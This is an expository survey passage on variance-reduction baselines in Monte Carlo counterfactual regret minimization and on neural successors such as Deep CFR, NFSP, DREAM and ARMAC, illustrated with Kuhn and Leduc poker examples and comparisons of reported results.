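At the end of the episode, $\hat u(z)$ is the payoff $u_i(z)$. Each $\hat u(h)$ then goes into the formula one move further up, so a decision near the start of the game receives a value that the baselines below it have already corrected. Schmid and colleagues call this bootstrapping. The sampled regret is

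$$\tilde r(I, a) = \frac{\pi_{-i}^\sigma(h)}{\pi^\xi(h)}\,\big(\hat u(h, a) - \hat u(h)\big).$$

If every baseline is zero, these formulas reduce to outcome sampling.

To see that the average is unchanged, look at one action first. The episode takes $a$ with probability $\xi$, so the mean of $\hat u(h,a)$ is

$$\xi \left( b + \frac{\hat u(ha) - b}{\xi} \right) + (1 - \xi)\,b = \hat u(ha),$$

and the baseline has dropped out. The rest is induction from the end of the game. A finished history has its exact payoff. If the estimates one move further down are correct on average, then so is $\hat u(h,a)$, and so is the average $\hat u(h)$. Finally, an episode visits $h$ with probability $\pi^\xi(h)$, which cancels the denominator in the regret formula. The argument works for any baseline, so the guarantees for outcome sampling carry over.

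The induction also shows that the estimate is exact when $b(h,a)$ equals the true expected payoff after $a$ under the current strategies. At the last decision of the episode, the value passed up is the payoff, which equals the baseline. The correction $\hat u(ha) - b$ is therefore zero, even after division by a small probability, and the estimate equals the true value whichever action the episode took. The same then holds at every earlier decision. For this to work at every history, the baseline must depend on the history itself, including the cards that player $i$ cannot see.

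Computing perfect baselines would require traversing the whole game tree, so the program learns approximate ones. For each action at each information set, it keeps a running average of the corrected values from earlier episodes, giving the newest value half the weight. This works because the strategies change gradually, so recent values are usually close to the current ones.

### The King again

In the earlier Kuhn example, player 1 holds the King and both players choose every action with probability 1/2. A bet is worth 1.5 and a pass 0.75, and the true regret for betting is 0.125. The estimate of this regret from one episode has a variance of 0.69.

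Suppose the program has exact baselines at player 1's decisions and none at player 2's. At the first decision, the baselines are 1.5 for betting and 0.75 for passing. Let $v$ be the value returned by the rest of the episode. If player 1 bet, the estimate for betting is $1.5 + (v - 1.5)/\tfrac12 = 2v - 1.5$, and the estimate for passing is 0.75. The regret for betting is half the difference between these estimates, $v - 1.125$. If player 1 passed, the same calculation gives $1.125 - v$.

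After a bet, $v$ is 2 if player 2 calls and 1 if player 2 folds. After two passes it is 1. After a pass and a bet, player 1 chooses again between calling, worth 2, and folding, worth −1. The baselines there are exact, so $v$ is their average, 0.5, whichever action player 1 takes.

With exact baselines at player 2's decisions too, $v$ no longer depends on what player 2 does. It is 1.5 after a bet and 0.75 after a pass, so the sampled regret is 0.375 in every episode where player 1 has the King.

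| Episode | Probability | No baselines | Baselines at player 1's decisions | Baselines at both players' decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| King: bet, call | 1/12 | +2 | +0.875 | +0.375 |
| King: bet, fold | 1/12 | +1 | −0.125 | +0.375 |
| King: pass, pass | 1/12 | −1 | +0.125 | +0.375 |
| King: pass, bet, call | 1/24 | −2 | +0.625 | +0.375 |
| King: pass, bet, fold | 1/24 | +1 | +0.625 | +0.375 |
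| Player 1 has another card | 2/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Variance | | 0.69 | 0.083 | 0.031 |

For the middle column, the mean of the squares is

$$\frac{0.875^2 + 0.125^2 + 0.125^2}{12} + \frac{0.625^2 + 0.625^2}{24} \approx 0.099,$$

and subtracting $0.125^2 \approx 0.016$ leaves 0.083. For the last column it is $0.375^2/3 \approx 0.047$, which leaves 0.031. The remaining noise comes only from whether player 1 gets the King. It is the same as the variance of chance sampling, which looks at five finished histories per update instead of one.

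In the fifth row, player 1 passes with the King, the best hand, then folds and loses a chip. Without baselines, the program counts the loss against the pass. With baselines, it counts the loss against the fold, and the pass gets 0.5, the value of the position it led to.

If the opponent plays its current strategy, player 1 can apply baselines at its own decisions using only its own observations, moves and payoffs, so the drop from 0.69 to 0.083 is possible under bandit feedback. The further drop to 0.031 requires the opponent's action probabilities, because at an opponent's decision the average $\hat u(h)$ includes actions the opponent did not take.

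Schmid and colleagues work through a hand of Kuhn poker with made-up baselines, and their example shows how much a bad baseline can increase the variance. Player 1 has bet with the King. Player 2 holds the Queen and folds with probability 3/4, which wins player 1 one chip, or calls with probability 1/4, which wins player 1 two chips. The bet is therefore worth 1.25. The baselines for player 1 are −2 for a fold, which is badly wrong, and +1 for a call. The program samples the two actions equally often. If it samples the call, the estimate for calling is $1 + (2-1)/\tfrac12 = 3$, and the estimated value of the bet is $\tfrac14 \times 3 + \tfrac34 \times (-2) = -0.75$. If it samples the fold, the estimated value is 3.25. These average 1.25, but both lie outside the possible range of 1 to 2 chips. With baselines of zero, the two estimates would have been 1 and 1.5, with a variance 64 times lower.

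### Results in Leduc poker

Schmid and colleagues tested VR-MCCFR on Leduc poker, which has a six-card deck with two suits and three ranks. Each player gets one private card, and one public card appears between the two betting rounds.

With ordinary CFR updates, baselines made the sampled algorithm about ten times faster. With CFR+ updates, the speedup was about 250 times, and one million iterations reached the same exploitability as hundreds of millions without baselines. The speedup grew during the run as the baselines improved.

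To check that lower variance was the reason for the faster convergence, Schmid and colleagues sampled 1,000 alternative episodes from every information set the program visited and measured how much the value estimates varied. Without baselines the variance stayed roughly constant throughout the run, while with them it kept falling and ended about a thousand times lower. They also ran a version with perfect baselines, which would be too slow to compute in a large game. It was well ahead at first, but after a million iterations the learned baselines had nearly caught up, so in Leduc poker there was little left to gain from better ones.

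This was the first time that CFR+ worked efficiently with sampling. Passing with the King is an example of why baselines would help. With fixed strategies and no baselines, the CFR+ total for this action is positive about 62 percent of the time. With exact baselines at player 1's decisions, that falls to 27 percent, and the total averages only about 0.05. With exact baselines at both players' decisions, the sampled regret for passing is always −0.375 or zero, so the total stays at zero.

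Schmid gives a more general reason in the 2021 thesis. The error in the average of $T$ noisy samples shrinks as $s/\sqrt{T}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of one sample. CFR+ with exact regrets often converges much faster than $1/\sqrt{T}$, but a sampled version cannot keep that speed unless $s$ is very small.

### Why the baseline must depend on the action

Baselines were already standard in reinforcement learning, but researchers had mostly used a single baseline for each situation, and those who tried a separate baseline for each action had found little benefit. Bootstrapping was also uncommon. Schmid and colleagues therefore ran CFR+ with each of these two features, separate action baselines and bootstrapping, switched off in turn. All the reduced versions beat sampling without baselines, but the improvement was very small unless the program used both features.

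The formulas suggest an explanation. Suppose the baseline is the same number $c$ for every action at a history, and the episode took $a'$. Then

$$\hat u(h) = c + \frac{\sigma(a' \mid h)}{\xi(a' \mid h)}\,\big(\hat u(ha') - c\big).$$

If the program samples from the current strategy, the fraction is 1 and $c$ cancels, so bootstrapping with a baseline that ignores the action passes a value up the tree that is as noisy as before. Without bootstrapping, even a good action-dependent baseline reduces only the noise from the decision where it is applied, and all the noise from later moves remains.

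In the King example with baselines at both players' decisions, dropping either feature has the same effect. After "pass, bet, fold", the value that reaches the first decision is the raw payoff of −1 instead of 0.75, and the sampled regret for betting is +2.125 instead of +0.375. The variance is 0.27 in both cases, compared with 0.031 with both features and 0.69 with no baselines. (Schmid and colleagues sampled all actions equally often, so in their experiments the cancellation was exact only where the strategy was also uniform.)

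Schmid gives another explanation for the difference from reinforcement learning. A single learner in a fixed environment usually settles on one best action and samples it nearly always, so the values of the other actions hardly matter. In a game with hidden information, a player must keep mixing actions, and the program must keep sampling all of them.

### Baselines for histories

VR-MCCFR uses one baseline for all histories that player $i$ cannot tell apart. This does no harm when the player holds the King, which beats both other cards. But calling a bet with the Queen wins 2 chips against the Jack and loses 2 against the King, so the best single baseline for calling is 0, which is wrong by 2 chips every time.

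The true regret for calling is 1/12, and the estimate from one episode had a variance of 0.41. With exact averages as baselines, 0 for calling and −1 for folding, the sampled regret for calling is +2.5 after a call against the Jack, −1.5 after a call against the King, and +0.5 after a fold. This only reduces the variance to 0.37. If the baselines depend on the bettor's card, the sampled regret is always +1.5 against the Jack and −0.5 against the King, and the variance falls to 0.20.

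This is the main idea of Davis and colleagues. They let the baseline $b(h,a)$ depend on the full history, which a program can do in self-play because it deals both hands itself. They proved that the variance then depends on the errors of the baselines:

$$\mathrm{Var}\big[\hat u(h,a)\big] \;\le\; \sum_{h'a'} \frac{\pi^\sigma(ha, h'a')^2}{\pi^\xi(h, h'a')}\,\big(u(h'a') - b(h',a')\big)^2.$$

The sum runs over $a$ and every action that could follow it. The term $u(h'a')$ is the expected payoff after action $a'$ at $h'$ under the current strategies. If the program samples from those strategies, the fractions for each later move add up to at most $1/\xi(a \mid h)$, so the bound grows only in proportion to the number of moves left.

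Exploration brings the exponential growth back. If a player's strategy always plays the same one of three actions, a program with an exploration rate of 0.6 samples that action with probability 0.6, and each such decision multiplies the fractions by $1/0.6$. After ten decisions the factor is about 165, and with uniform sampling it is 59,049. Good baselines multiply this factor by a small squared error but do not remove it. They also do not reduce the weight for the player's own earlier moves, which can still reach about two million at the tenth decision.

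Davis and colleagues compared several baselines on Leduc poker, all with CFR+ updates and 20 runs each:

- The static baseline is the value of a fixed strategy that calls every bet and never bets itself. The program can work it out from the size of the pot and a stored table of winning chances, without walking the tree.
- The learned history baseline is a running average like that of VR-MCCFR, but with a separate value for each history.
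- The predictive baseline estimates what an action will be worth under the next strategy. On the way back up an episode, the program has just updated the regrets, so it can already compute the next strategies. It evaluates the same episode a second time with them and stores the result, replacing the old value.

They sampled single episodes, as in outcome sampling. When the program sampled every action equally often, the information-set baseline of VR-MCCFR was only modestly better than no baseline, and the other three were significantly better still. When the opponent played its current strategy during sampling, the gap narrowed, but the information-set baseline remained noticeably worse. The static baseline's success is surprising because it never learns, but evidently even a rough idea of who holds the better cards removes a lot of noise.

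Leduc poker also favors algorithms without baselines, because many of its expected payoffs are close to zero, the value outcome sampling assumes. Davis and colleagues therefore had player 2 give player 1 an extra 100 chips after every game. This payment doesn't depend on how anyone plays, so it leaves the best strategies unchanged, but it makes a baseline of zero wrong by about 100. In this version, the algorithm converged far faster with any of the learned baselines than without one. The information-set baseline did relatively well early on, because every visit to an information set improves the estimate for all its histories.

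The same payment in Kuhn poker would raise the variance for betting the King from 0.69 to about 3,400. Using 100 as the guess for every action would bring it back to 0.69. Any game where one side has a large built-in advantage has this problem to some degree.

### Updating every private hand at once

The single-episode results were much less impressive than the 250-fold speedup reported in 2018. Davis and colleagues attributed the difference to Schmid and colleagues' experimental setup. The 2018 program sampled one sequence of public events (the bets and the public card) rather than also sampling a private card for each player. It then updated all the private cards each player could hold, which in Leduc poker means six hands per player at once. Schmid and colleagues had described this only as a vector form of CFR. Davis and colleagues defined it formally and named it public outcome sampling.

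In Kuhn poker, public outcome sampling draws one of the five betting sequences and evaluates it for all six deals. When the sequence starts with a bet, the program adds the Queen's regrets against the Jack and the King, each with weight 1/12, and divides the sum by 1/2, the probability of sampling the bet. Without baselines, the sampled regret for calling is 0 if the program samples a call, because the win against the Jack and the loss against the King cancel, and 1/3 if it samples a fold. With exact baselines, the sampled regret is 1/6 in both cases.

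| Baselines | One episode at a time | Public outcome sampling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.41 | 0.021 |
| Exact, one per information set | 0.37 | 0.007 |
| Exact, one per history | 0.20 | 0.007 |

The table shows the variance of the regret for calling. Updating all hands together cuts this variance by a factor of 20, even without a baseline. It also makes the information-set baseline useful, because the errors against the Jack and the King now occur in the same update and cancel.

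In Leduc poker with public outcome sampling, every baseline was significantly better than using no baseline. The static baseline did well early and then fell behind. The information-set baseline was clearly worse than the history and predictive baselines. Davis and colleagues suggest this is because it has to learn how likely each of the opponent's hands is, and those probabilities change whenever the opponent's strategy does. The history baseline's measured variance was less than a tenth of the information-set baseline's.

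With the predictive baseline, the variance fell to zero. Davis and colleagues proved that once the program has sampled every finished history below $h$ at least once, the predictive baseline at $h$ equals the exact value under the current strategies, and the estimated value of $h$ has no variance.

Public outcome sampling is essential to this proof because, with single episodes, a stored value can go out of date without being corrected. Suppose an episode deals the Jack to the bettor and the Queen to the second player. The update changes how the second player responds to any bet when holding the Queen. This also changes the value of betting the King against the Queen, but the episode did not visit that history, so the history's baseline stays the same. Public outcome sampling visits both deals together. Any update that changes the value of a history also passes through that history and corrects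 its baseline.

A proof by induction shows that the baseline always equals the value that the current strategies would have if every payoff not yet seen were zero. Once every payoff has been seen, the baseline is exact. A program can reach this state immediately by starting with one full CFR walk, or with a strategy whose values are already known. From then on, every update uses exact values, as in full CFR, but only along the sampled path.

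Davis and colleagues also added baselines to Šustr and colleagues' method, which re-solves the rest of the game before each move. In Leduc poker, with the same number of position evaluations per move, the sampled version without baselines could not compete with versions that traverse the whole lookahead tree. With baselines, it clearly beat full traversal with CFR and slightly beat full traversal with CFR+.

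### Noise from the cards

Exact values and public outcome sampling remove the noise from how an episode continues and from the opponent's hidden cards. The remaining noise comes from which parts of the game the program visits. Davis and colleagues pointed out that one could now choose the sampling strategy purely to reduce this noise, but left that to future work.

Uneven deals add to this noise. In the King example, all the variance that remains with perfect baselines comes from whether player 1 gets the King. In 3,000 independent deals, player 1 will get the King about 1,000 times, give or take 26, and that deviation causes error in the program's regrets even if every value is exact.

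*Correlated Chance Sampling for Monte Carlo Counterfactual Regret Minimization* reduces this error by sampling chance outcomes more evenly. Each chance event in the tree starts with a random number between 0 and 1. At every visit, the program adds the golden ratio's fractional part, about 0.618, keeps the fractional part of the sum, and uses it to pick the outcome. These numbers spread out almost evenly, so after $N$ visits the frequency of each outcome differs from its probability by at most about $\log N / N$, compared with about $1/\sqrt{N}$ for independent draws.

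With external sampling, this dealing rule lowered exploitability by 28 percent in Kuhn poker and 25 percent in Leduc poker, averaged over 200 pairs of runs. The reduction was 4 percent in four-card Goofspiel, and there was none in Bluff. There was also none in four endgames from no-limit hold'em, probably because the program visited most chance events there only a few times. The rule makes successive deals depend on one another, and nobody has proved that the algorithm still converges.

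In the same experiments, a simple baseline at the opponent's decisions had no detectable effect in either poker game over 20 pairs of runs. Dealing the cards evenly helped as much with the baseline as without it. The baseline result is weak evidence about VR-MCCFR, which corrects for large importance weights that external sampling doesn't have.

### What baselines cost

Baselines add little computation time, which remains proportional to the length of the episode and the number of actions at each decision. Memory is the larger problem, because a history baseline stores one number for each action at each history, so the table grows with the game tree. In One-Card Poker, the 500-card version of Kuhn poker, each decision point has 500 information sets but 249,500 histories. The regret table has about 4,000 entries, while a table of history baselines would have about two million. If a game needs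 sampling because its tree is too large to traverse in full, this table will usually be too large to store.

The best baselines also need more access to the game than outcome sampling does. History baselines require access to the hidden state during training, although the finished strategy does not use the hidden cards. Public outcome sampling requires the rules, because the program must list every private hand and know its probability. It also takes a lot of computation when players can hold many hands, as in hold'em, although a graphics processor can do much of this work in parallel. It may save nothing in games with hidden moves. In Princess and Monster, neither player sees the other move, so almost nothing is public until the game ends, and public outcome sampling would have to walk nearly the whole tree.

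A learner that sees only what its own player sees can use only information-set baselines at its own decisions. These remove most of the noise for the King but almost none for the Queen. Davis and colleagues suggested replacing the baseline table with a learned function, such as a neural network, which would need far less memory and could generalize from one history to similar ones.

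## Neural networks trained on sampled episodes (2018–2025)

A table of history baselines grows with the game tree, and in large games even the regret table becomes useless. This is partly a memory problem, but outcome sampling must also visit an information set many times for the errors of single episodes to average out, and in a large game most information sets never come up twice. Xu and colleagues count about 1.5 billion information sets in Flop Hold'em, a form of limit hold'em that ends after the second betting round. If a program plays 100 million episodes and each one passes through five information sets, at least two thirds of the table is still empty. In full limit hold'em, which has more than $10^{14}$ information sets, a program that played a million episodes per second for a year would average fewer than two visits to each.

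Poker programmers long dealt with this by abstraction, which means grouping similar hands, as Zinkevich and colleagues had done to shrink hold'em. Designing the groups takes a good deal of poker knowledge. It is also circular, because which hands belong together depends on how equilibrium players use them, and the equilibrium is what the program is trying to find. A neural network can replace these designed groups. It takes the cards and bets as input and outputs one number per action, and training it on one information set also changes its output at similar ones.

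### Deep CFR and the simulator it needs

Deep CFR replaces the regret table with a neural network, which has 98,948 parameters in Flop Hold'em. On each iteration, the algorithm makes a fixed number of external-sampling passes through the game for one player. At each of that player's information sets, it tries every action, subtracts the value of the current strategy from the value of each action, and stores the differences in a memory. It then trains a new network to predict these differences and applies regret matching to the network's output to get the next strategy.

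The network learns an average where CFR's table holds a sum. This does no harm, for the following reason. A pass reaches information set $I$ with probability $\pi_{-i}^{\sigma^t}(I)$, since the player tries all its own actions. Given that a pass gets there, the stored difference for action $a$ has the mean

$$\frac{r^t(I,a)}{\pi_{-i}^{\sigma^t}(I)},$$

which is called the advantage of $a$. For the second player in Kuhn poker who holds the Queen and faces a bet, the first iteration gives calling a regret of 1/12 and the information set a reach of 1/6, so the advantage is 0.5. Iterations in which the opponent leads to $I$ more often also contribute more entries to the memory. The average of all entries is therefore

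$$\frac{\sum_t r^t(I,a)}{\sum_t \pi_{-i}^{\sigma^t}(I)}.$$

The denominator is the same for every action, and regret matching uses only the proportions between actions, so it returns the same strategy as CFR.

This argument holds only if the memory represents all iterations equally. Deep CFR stores up to 40 million entries per player. Once the memory is full, it uses reservoir sampling, which replaces entries at random so that the memory remains a uniform sample of everything seen so far. With a memory of only the latest entries, exploitability in Flop Hold'em began to rise once the memory was full. Two other choices mattered about as much. Retraining the old network on each iteration, instead of training a new one from scratch, raised the final exploitability by about 50 percent. So did playing uniformly at random when the network predicts no positive advantage, instead of taking the action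 with the highest prediction as Deep CFR does.

Networks make errors, and the convergence theorem in *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* includes them. Let $\ell$ be the amount by which a network's mean squared error exceeds the smallest possible one. With high probability, the average regret then falls towards a level of at most

$$4\,|\mathcal{I}_i|\,\sqrt{|A_i|\,\Delta_i\,\ell}$$

and more iterations cannot be relied on to bring it lower. In Flop Hold'em, with three actions and payoffs scaled to a range of 1, this guarantee is empty unless $\ell$ is below about $4 \times 10^{-20}$. Nobody trains networks to that accuracy, so the evidence for Deep CFR is its measured performance.

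In Flop Hold'em, Deep CFR reached an exploitability of 37 thousandths of a big blind per game (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets), about as low as an abstraction with 3.6 million groups. In full limit hold'em, it lost by 11 thousandths per game to an abstraction with 330 million groups. In 2007, human professionals lost by about 52 thousandths per game to a program with an abstraction of roughly that size. Making fewer passes per iteration slowed Deep CFR down but led to the same final exploitability, whereas training the networks for fewer steps raised it. Most of the remaining error therefore seems to come from the networks, not from sampling noise.

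Deep CFR needs a perfect simulator because its passes use external sampling, so no one could train it from a record of played hands alone.

CFR's output is the average strategy, so Deep CFR trains one more network at the end to imitate the strategies of all iterations. Steinberger (2019), in *Single Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, removed this network and its errors by storing the advantage network of every iteration. Before each game, the program draws one stored network at random and follows it until the game ends. The chance of reaching $I$ and then taking $a$ is $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \pi_i^{\sigma^t}(I)\,\sigma_i^t(a \mid I)$, and dividing by the chance of reaching $I$ gives exactly the reach-weighted average from CFR. Drawing a new network at every move would lose those weights. In poker, Steinberger's version had lower exploitability than Deep CFR and beat it in direct play.

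### Fictitious self-play, which needs only episodes

Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, had already trained networks on whole episodes without a simulator. Their method, neural fictitious self-play, builds on fictitious play, in which each player repeatedly chooses a best response to the opponent's average behavior so far. In two-player zero-sum games, the players' average strategies converge to an equilibrium.

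Each player has two networks. One estimates the value of every action by Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method. After each move, it shifts its estimate for that action towards the payoff if the game has ended, or otherwise towards the highest estimated value at the player's next decision. Always taking the action with the highest estimated value is an approximate best response. The other network learns to imitate the player's past best responses, and so represents their average.

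One network learns a best response to the opponent's average strategy, so it needs episodes in which the opponent plays that strategy. The other learns the player's own average strategy, so it needs examples of the player's best responses. Heinrich and Silver compromise by having each player follow its best response in one episode out of ten and its average strategy in the other nine.

Neural fictitious self-play uses no importance weights, because Q-learning takes the maximum estimated value at the player's next decision, whatever the player actually did there. Neither network takes the opponent's cards as input. The method therefore works under bandit feedback, unlike Deep CFR and most of the later methods.

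In Leduc poker, neural fictitious self-play (NFSP) reached an exploitability of 0.06, which the exact version of the procedure reaches after about 1,000 passes over the whole tree. Ordinary deep Q-learning diverged in the same game. NFSP also diverged when its imitation memory kept only recent play, and it stopped improving when players followed their best responses half the time. Heinrich and Silver reported that in limit hold'em it came close to the performance of programs built on expert abstractions. In later tests reported in *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, NFSP lost to Deep CFR by 43 thousandths of a big blind per game, and by 40 thousandths to a strategy computed with an abstraction of only 3.3 million groups.

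### DREAM, step by step

DREAM aims to combine the speed of CFR with fictitious self-play's ability to learn without a game model. Steinberger and colleagues found that Single Deep CFR performs poorly when it uses outcome sampling instead of external sampling. They suspected that the variance of the estimates was the cause, so DREAM adds a learned baseline to reduce it. One iteration goes as follows.

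1. The program plays a batch of episodes for one player, 900 in Leduc poker and 50,000 in Flop Hold'em. This player explores at rate $\epsilon$ and the opponent plays its current strategy, as in ordinary outcome sampling.
2. It works back up each episode with the baseline formulas of Schmid and colleagues. In place of a table, a network $\hat Q$ supplies the guess for each action. Its input is everything that both players know.
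3. At each of the player's information sets, it subtracts the estimated value of the current strategy from the estimated value of each action, and stores the differences in a reservoir memory.
4. It trains a fresh advantage network on this memory, and regret matching turns the output into the player's next strategy.
5. It also updates $\hat Q$, using a memory of recent moves. The target for a move is the payoff or, if the game goes on, the value that $\hat Q$ gives to the next decision under the current strategies.
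6. It saves the advantage network. At the end, the saved networks represent the average strategy, as in Single Deep CFR.

The baseline covers the players' actions but not the cards. A baseline for a deal would have to be averaged over all possible deals with their probabilities, and a program that learns from episodes does not know these. The luck of the cards thus stays in the estimates. In Flop Hold'em that includes the three public cards, which can turn a losing hand into a winning one. (Programmers should note that the published formula for step 2 has a minus sign where it needs a plus.)

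In step 4, each stored sample has a weight in the training error of one over $\pi_i^\xi(I)$, the probability that the player's own sampled moves led to $I$. In Deep CFR this wasn't necessary because the player tried everything. Suppose that the player gets to $I$ in half the episodes of one iteration and a tenth of the episodes of the next, while the opponent behaves the same in both. Let the advantage of some action there be +1 at first and −2 afterwards. CFR would add these up and conclude that the action is bad. The memory, however, contains five samples of +1 for every sample of −2, and their plain average is +0.5. With weights of 2 and 10 the average becomes

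$$\frac{5 \times 2 \times 1 \;-\; 1 \times 10 \times 2}{5 \times 2 + 1 \times 10} = -0.5,$$

which has the right sign and is half of CFR's sum, as it should be after two iterations.

DREAM moves the part of the importance weight that comes from the player's earlier moves out of the network's targets and into the weights of the training samples. This keeps the targets in a manageable range. But a sample from an information set that the player reaches once in ten thousand episodes still counts ten thousand times as much as one from the start of the game, and a few such samples can dominate training.

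Steinberger and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-p$,

$$R_i^T \le \frac{\Delta_i}{\sqrt{T}}\left(|\mathcal{I}_i|\sqrt{|A_i|} + 2\left(\frac{|A_i|}{\epsilon}\right)^{d}\sqrt{2\log\frac{1}{p}}\right),$$

where $d$ is the largest number of decisions that the player can face in one game. The left term is the 2007 bound for full CFR, and the right one is the price of sampling. The price now comes as an addition, where the 2009 bound multiplied everything by it. In Leduc poker a player makes at most four decisions, so with $\epsilon = 0.6$ and $p = 0.05$ the left term is about 810 and the right one about 3,060. For a player with ten decisions the right one is about 48 million.

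The bound does not depend on the quality of the baseline $\hat Q$. Network errors add a constant, as in Deep CFR. The theory therefore shows that DREAM is sound but doesn't explain why it should beat plain outcome sampling, and the case for that advantage rests on experiments.

### How well DREAM works

Steinberger and colleagues compared the exploitability of DREAM and Single Deep CFR after equal numbers of visited game states, with three runs per setting. An external-sampling pass through Leduc poker visits about 2.6 times as many states as one episode, so Single Deep CFR ran 346 passes per iteration and DREAM ran 900 episodes.

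In Leduc poker, DREAM did as well as Single Deep CFR without using a simulator, and it needed only about a hundredth as many samples as neural fictitious self-play. Outcome sampling without the baseline did badly. Since that version differs from DREAM only in lacking the baseline, this is good evidence that variance caused the poor results. The baseline added little computation because $\hat Q$ needed few training steps per iteration.

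The Flop Hold'em results are harder to interpret. The game is too large to calculate exploitability exactly on a routine basis, so Steinberger and colleagues trained a separate reinforcement learning program to play against each finished strategy and measured the program's winnings over a million hands. Each measurement took 12 hours and gives only a lower bound, since a better opponent might win more. By this measure, DREAM was far less exploitable than neural fictitious self-play after several days of training. However, they ran neural fictitious self-play with its published settings for limit hold'em and did not tune it for Flop Hold'em.

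Liu, Li and Togelius (2020), in *Model-Free Neural Counterfactual Regret Minimization with Bootstrap Learning*, repeated the comparison with their own implementations and got a different ranking. The table shows exploitability in Flop Hold'em, in thousandths of a big blind per game.

| Algorithm | *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Deep CFR | 37 | 47, later rising to 73 |
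| Neural fictitious self-play | 47 | about 100 |
| DREAM | not tested | never as low as 100 |
| Deep CFR with outcome sampling | not tested | never as low as 100 |
| Neural ReCFR-B (Liu and colleagues' own method) | not tested | 50.5 |

DREAM still beat outcome sampling without a baseline, but it lost its earlier advantage over fictitious self-play in large games. Liu and colleagues chose the settings for fictitious self-play by experiment and gave DREAM its published ones, the reverse of the earlier comparison. Fictitious self-play also did about twice as badly here as in the tests from 2018. Results from different implementations of the same algorithm in this field can evidently differ by a factor of two, so smaller differences are weak evidence.

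### Learning without regret totals

The method that came out ahead of DREAM in that test, Neural ReCFR-B, does not learn regrets at all. Liu and colleagues compute substitutes for them from the average strategies. For each action at an information set, a network estimates a value $u(a)$, which is the expected payoff or the expected value of the player's next information set, when the opponent plays its average strategy. The value $v$ of the information set itself is the number that satisfies

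$$\sum_a \max\big(u(a) - v,\, 0\big)^2 = \beta,$$

and regret matching uses the differences $u(a) - v$ as if they were regrets.

Suppose two actions are worth 1.0 and 0.8. With $\beta = 0.1$ the solution is $v = 0.7$, the differences are 0.3 and 0.1, and the player takes the better action three times out of four. With $\beta = 0.01$ the solution is $v = 0.9$, and the player always takes the better action. At $\beta = 0$ the method becomes fictitious play, and with another choice of $\beta$ it becomes CFR. Liu and colleagues shrink $\beta$ over the iterations and prove that the tabular version converges at the usual rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$.

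The training targets extend only one decision ahead, as in Q-learning, so they contain no importance weights. By Liu and colleagues' definition, though, the method is model-free only if $\beta$ doesn't depend on the rules of the game. The formula they used for $\beta$ in the experiments contains the chance probabilities and the range of payoffs, so the tested program used information that episodes alone would not have provided.

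Neural ReCFR-B needed more game-state visits than Deep CFR to reach its best result, $10^{10}$ compared with 600 million. It needed much less network training, reaching an exploitability of 100 with less than 4% of Deep CFR's training samples. After each program had trained for 20 days on full limit hold'em, Neural ReCFR-B beat Deep CFR by more than 150 thousandths of a big blind per game. Neither program seemed to have converged by then.

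### Replaying old strategies

*The Advantage Regret-Matching Actor-Critic* (Gruslys, Lanctot and colleagues, 2020) introduced ARMAC, an algorithm that keeps the regrets but avoids importance weights in another way. It stores up to 1,024 past strategies instead of past data. For each new episode, it draws an old iteration $j$ at random and has the opponent play its strategy from that iteration, while the player being updated uses a current exploring strategy. A second network, the critic, takes both players' observations as input and estimates the value of each action at a history. For every decision in the episode, ARMAC takes the critic's advantages for iteration $j$ and trains a network to predict their average.

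In the DREAM example, the plain average had the wrong sign because the player reached $I$ more often in one iteration than in the other. In ARMAC, the player plays toward $I$ in the same way for every old iteration that the program replays, so the player's own probabilities cancel, leaving the same ratio of sums that Deep CFR learns.

The program also uses the critic's value instead of the episode's outcome, so it never divides a payoff by the probability of later moves. Errors in the critic therefore bias the regrets, whereas in DREAM a bad $\hat Q$ makes the estimates noisier but leaves their average correct. Gruslys and colleagues accept the bias to avoid very large weights in long games.

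Gruslys and colleagues tested ARMAC on Leduc poker, five-card Goofspiel and Bluff with one die each. The best runs ended at exploitabilities of 0.18, 0.5 and 0.095, respectively. ARMAC did better than neural fictitious self-play in Bluff and worse in Goofspiel. In all three games it did far better than a network trained by outcome sampling, although some versions of that network used information-set baselines. This agrees with what Steinberger and colleagues found, but the outcome-sampling network was a weak implementation. Gruslys and colleagues point out that it was smaller, lacked poker-specific inputs, and trained on 44,288 samples in the time that the outcome-sampling program of Steinberger and colleagues trained on 512,000.

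They also ran ARMAC on no-limit hold'em with four allowed actions (fold, call, bet the size of the pot, bet everything), which has about $4.4 \times 10^{13}$ information sets. They estimated exploitability with local best response, a program that looks a few moves ahead and otherwise relies on a rule of thumb. With all four actions, it lost 519 chips per hand to ARMAC. When it could only fold or call, it won 46 chips per hand after ARMAC had trained for 18 days.

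A true best responder could never do worse with more actions to choose from, so the loss of 519 chips is due to the weakness of the test program and is almost no evidence about ARMAC's exploitability. The 46 chips is the useful figure, as a lower bound on that exploitability.

### Adding the faster variants of CFR

All these programs approximate ordinary CFR or its linear version, which gives iteration $t$ a weight of $t$. Over the same period, other fast tabular versions followed CFR+. Discounted CFR shrinks old totals at each step, and predictive versions use the latest regrets to estimate the next ones. A memory of all past samples cannot reproduce the resets in CFR+, because their result depends on the order of the regrets.

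In November 2025 Xu and colleagues got around this by training each new network on the output of the previous one. With $\hat R^{t-1}(I,a)$ for the previous network's output and $\bar r(I,a)$ for a new sampled advantage, the target is

$$\max\big(\hat R^{t-1}(I,a),\, 0\big)\,\frac{(t-1)^\alpha}{(t-1)^\alpha + 1} + \bar r(I,a).$$

The program can therefore empty its advantage memory after every iteration. It plays single episodes and computes $\bar r$ with a history baseline like DREAM's. This algorithm is called VR-DeepDCFR+. A predictive version, VR-DeepPDCFR+, adds a network that learns only the latest iteration's advantages.

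This design raises two theoretical worries. The first is that each network's errors pass into the next. Liu and colleagues had already criticized an earlier method, Double Neural CFR, because such errors can accumulate without limit. The discount does little to prevent this. With $\alpha = 2$ it halves the total at the second iteration, but by the tenth it removes only one part in 82. The second worry is that the totals sum advantages instead of counterfactual regrets. If the opponent's play leads to $I$ with probability 0.9 in one iteration and 0.1 in another, CFR gives the first iteration nine times the weight of the second, while this method weights them equally. Xu and colleagues describe the method as a weighted form of CFR, but their theorems cover only the average value of the training targets, not convergence.

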